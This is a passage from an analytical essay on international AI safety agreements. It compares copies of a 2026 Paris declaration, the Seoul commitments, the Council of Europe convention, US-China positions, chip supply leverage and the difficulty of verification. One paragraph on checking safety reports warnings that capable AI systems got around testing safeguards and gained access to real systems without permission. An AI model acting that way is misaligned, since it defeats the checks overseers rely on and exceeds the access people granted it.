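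Published copies of the declaration list different signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, as does Stanciuc. The copy Government.nl published the next day lists nine governments and nine companies, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and omitting the Japanese company Sakana AI. The three governments probably signed late, since the Canadian page describes the declaration as open to new endorsements. Sakana AI may have withdrawn or been left off by mistake.

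Even the wording differs between copies. The Canadian copy calls for urgent results in "transparency, incident reporting and risk management", while the Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add "verification". This is a substantive difference, but it has no legal consequence here. In a treaty, lawyers would have to settle which version was authentic.

### Continuity or repetition?

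The Paris signatories wrote that earlier efforts, including the Seoul company commitments, had "laid the groundwork" for cooperation. They also recognised a role for the institutes' network in making evaluations comparable. These references show that the earlier work had some influence on the drafters, but they took little effort to include. A review of what happened to the earlier promises, or a new promise that extends an old one, would be better evidence of continuity.

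By that standard, the references to the Seoul commitments look mostly like repetition. The signatories did not ask which companies had kept them, and Mistral signed in Paris although it had never published the safety framework it promised in Seoul. Much of the rest of the text, such as the promises on outside evaluation and internal governance, overlaps with what the companies had already promised in Seoul. Only five of the twenty companies that made the Seoul commitments are on the Dutch list (Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI). Google and Meta did not sign.

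The shutdown promise and the reference to the network are exceptions. The promise covers models that a company uses only internally, where a dangerous model might first cause harm, and it calls for a specific mechanism. The network exists, employs experts and could produce the common methods that the signatories want. If its members publish comparable test results in 2027, that would be good evidence that a small part of the Seoul agenda led to lasting cooperation.

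Britain wants to go further through the G20, whose presidency it holds in 2027. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers report risks and incidents, independent experts can check how developers manage risks, and bad actors cannot obtain AI. The AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

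One advantage of choosing the G20 is that both the United States and China belong to it. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain needs them both. But G20 leaders normally agree their texts by consensus, so either country could insist on a text as mild as the New Delhi declaration.

Britain has also put international agreement ahead of its own dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That order looks wrong, given how quickly the EU and California acted alone.

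In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) also doubt how much influence Britain has abroad, noting that it lacks America's direct influence over the industry, the EU's power to shape markets and China's economic weight.

### The one binding treaty

The Council of Europe's AI convention gives some idea of what governments would accept in a binding text. Ten parties signed it when it opened for signature on 5 September 2024, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and the European Union. Canada, Japan and Switzerland followed in early 2025. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from Council of Europe members, and it did not have them a year after opening.

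The convention requires its parties to ensure that AI use is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They have to assess risks, give people ways to complain, and consider whether to ban some uses. These duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each party can apply the convention's rules or address the risks by "other appropriate measures", so the campaign to exclude the private sector partly succeeded.

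The convention's exemptions matter more for severe risks. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It also excludes most research and development on systems not yet available for use, which would include a frontier model still in training. It contains no capability thresholds or promise to hold back a dangerous model. The non-binding Seoul texts, from both ministers and companies, went further in that respect.

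The convention also has little enforcement. Parties report to a conference of the parties, settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means, and can leave with about three months' notice. This is what one would expect if governments accept legal duties mainly when those duties require little of them.

Governments do not always find declarations easier to sign than treaties. Keir Starmer's government signed the binding convention in September 2024 but refused to sign the non-binding Paris statement five months later. It objected to the Paris text's content, and it may have considered the convention safe because British law already did much of what the convention required.

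### Who would have to agree

Frontier AI development, like CFC production, is concentrated in a few countries. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in their database of AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. An agreement between those two governments could cover most of the largest training runs, even if none of the other 88 countries that endorsed the New Delhi text joined.

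An agreement without one of them would be much less useful. Suppose companies willing to pause are eight months ahead of those that are not, and both groups had been improving at the same speed. If the leaders pause for more than eight months, the others overtake them. The pause might still allow valuable time for safety research, but the leaders would expect to be overtaken and would probably promise only a short one.

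Neither government seems close to such an agreement. Aguirre reports that at the UN in September 2026, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the Paris meeting in November, but neither the United States nor China signed the Paris text. China has endorsed three of the four summit texts and in 2025 proposed a new world organisation for AI cooperation, based in Shanghai. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the two countries as moving further apart, which raises the danger of the rival sets of principles that Shaffer and Pollack describe.

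The United States and China have agreed on one narrow point. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side gave up much, since neither wanted to hand that decision to a machine, but the agreement shows that they can agree when a promise requires little change and both fear the alternative.

Smaller countries have some leverage through the supply of chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japanese companies supply other essential equipment and materials. The Netherlands and Japan signed the Paris declaration. In principle they could make access to this equipment depend on safety rules, much as members of the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with non-members. So far they have restricted access mainly to support American controls aimed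 at China, which makes Chinese cooperation less likely.

Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI. He proposes another version of the ozone trade rules, in which every country would bar from its market any company that can't meet basic safety requirements. The threat of exclusion could work on a company that earns a lot abroad, but it would have little effect on a government that wants the most capable models for its own military.

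### Checking, cost and speed

Governments can check some things about AI fairly easily. Satellite images can show large data centres and their power supplies, and only a few factories make the best chips, so inspectors could in principle keep track of where the chips go. It is much harder to tell what the chips are doing, because the same data centre can train a new model or answer customers' questions.

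In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to verify that companies follow rules on training AI models. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model being trained, companies would keep records of each training run, and inspectors would later compare the two. Governments would also have to track chips closely enough to prevent secret stockpiles. Nobody has yet made such a system work between rival states, and both sides would have to trust the inspectors not to steal commercial or military secrets.

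Checking whether a model is safe is harder still. The signatories of the September Call warned that capable systems had got around testing safeguards and gained access to real systems without permission. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the leaders of Britain's AI Security Institute wrote in a letter to Burnham that there was "no reliable evidence" that current techniques could keep more capable systems safe. Inspectors could therefore confirm that a company had run the agreed tests without knowing whether its model was dangerous.

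The burden of restraint depends heavily on what governments ask for. Publishing test results, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers cost a large company little. Holding back a model could cost it billions in lost sales and let a competitor take its place, and governments would also worry about losing a military advantage. Governments also hope for investment, and Fortune's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes the New Delhi week as stronger on investment than on binding commitments. The summit texts and the Paris declaration deal mostly with the cheaper measures.

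This balance could change if governments come to fear losing control of the technology themselves, because that fear would lower the payoff from racing in the two-state example. The Hugging Face incident and the institute's letter could make governments more fearful. Britain has already put another £500 million into a package that includes testing frontier AI and stronger cyber defences, which is better evidence of a change in priorities than its signature in Paris.

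The pace of AI development may be the most important difference from the earlier cases. CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes Burnham as saying that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months". In its September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its models led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Even the fast cases among the earlier declarations took a year, twice as long as that six-month change, and the Council of Europe's negotiators needed about two years to draft their convention.

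Fast progress also makes a given inspection system less effective. In the repeated game described earlier, cooperation holds if d^k ≥ 1/3, where d is the value today of a point in the next round and k is the number of rounds that cheating takes to discover. Suppose that inspectors need six months to discover a secret training run. If each round, meaning each new generation of models, lasts six months, then k = 1 and d has to be at least 0.33. If a generation lasts only two months, the same six months cover three rounds, and d has to be at least 0.69. A government with a d of 0.5 would keep its promise in the first case and break it in the second. (This assumes that d stays the same for each generation, which is reasonable if governments mainly fear that the next one will settle the race.)

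Negotiators can write a treaty that changes quickly. The Montreal Protocol, for example, lets a two-thirds majority of its parties deepen cuts without new ratifications. The Council of Europe's convention has no such procedure, and its parties can amend it only if all of them accept the change.
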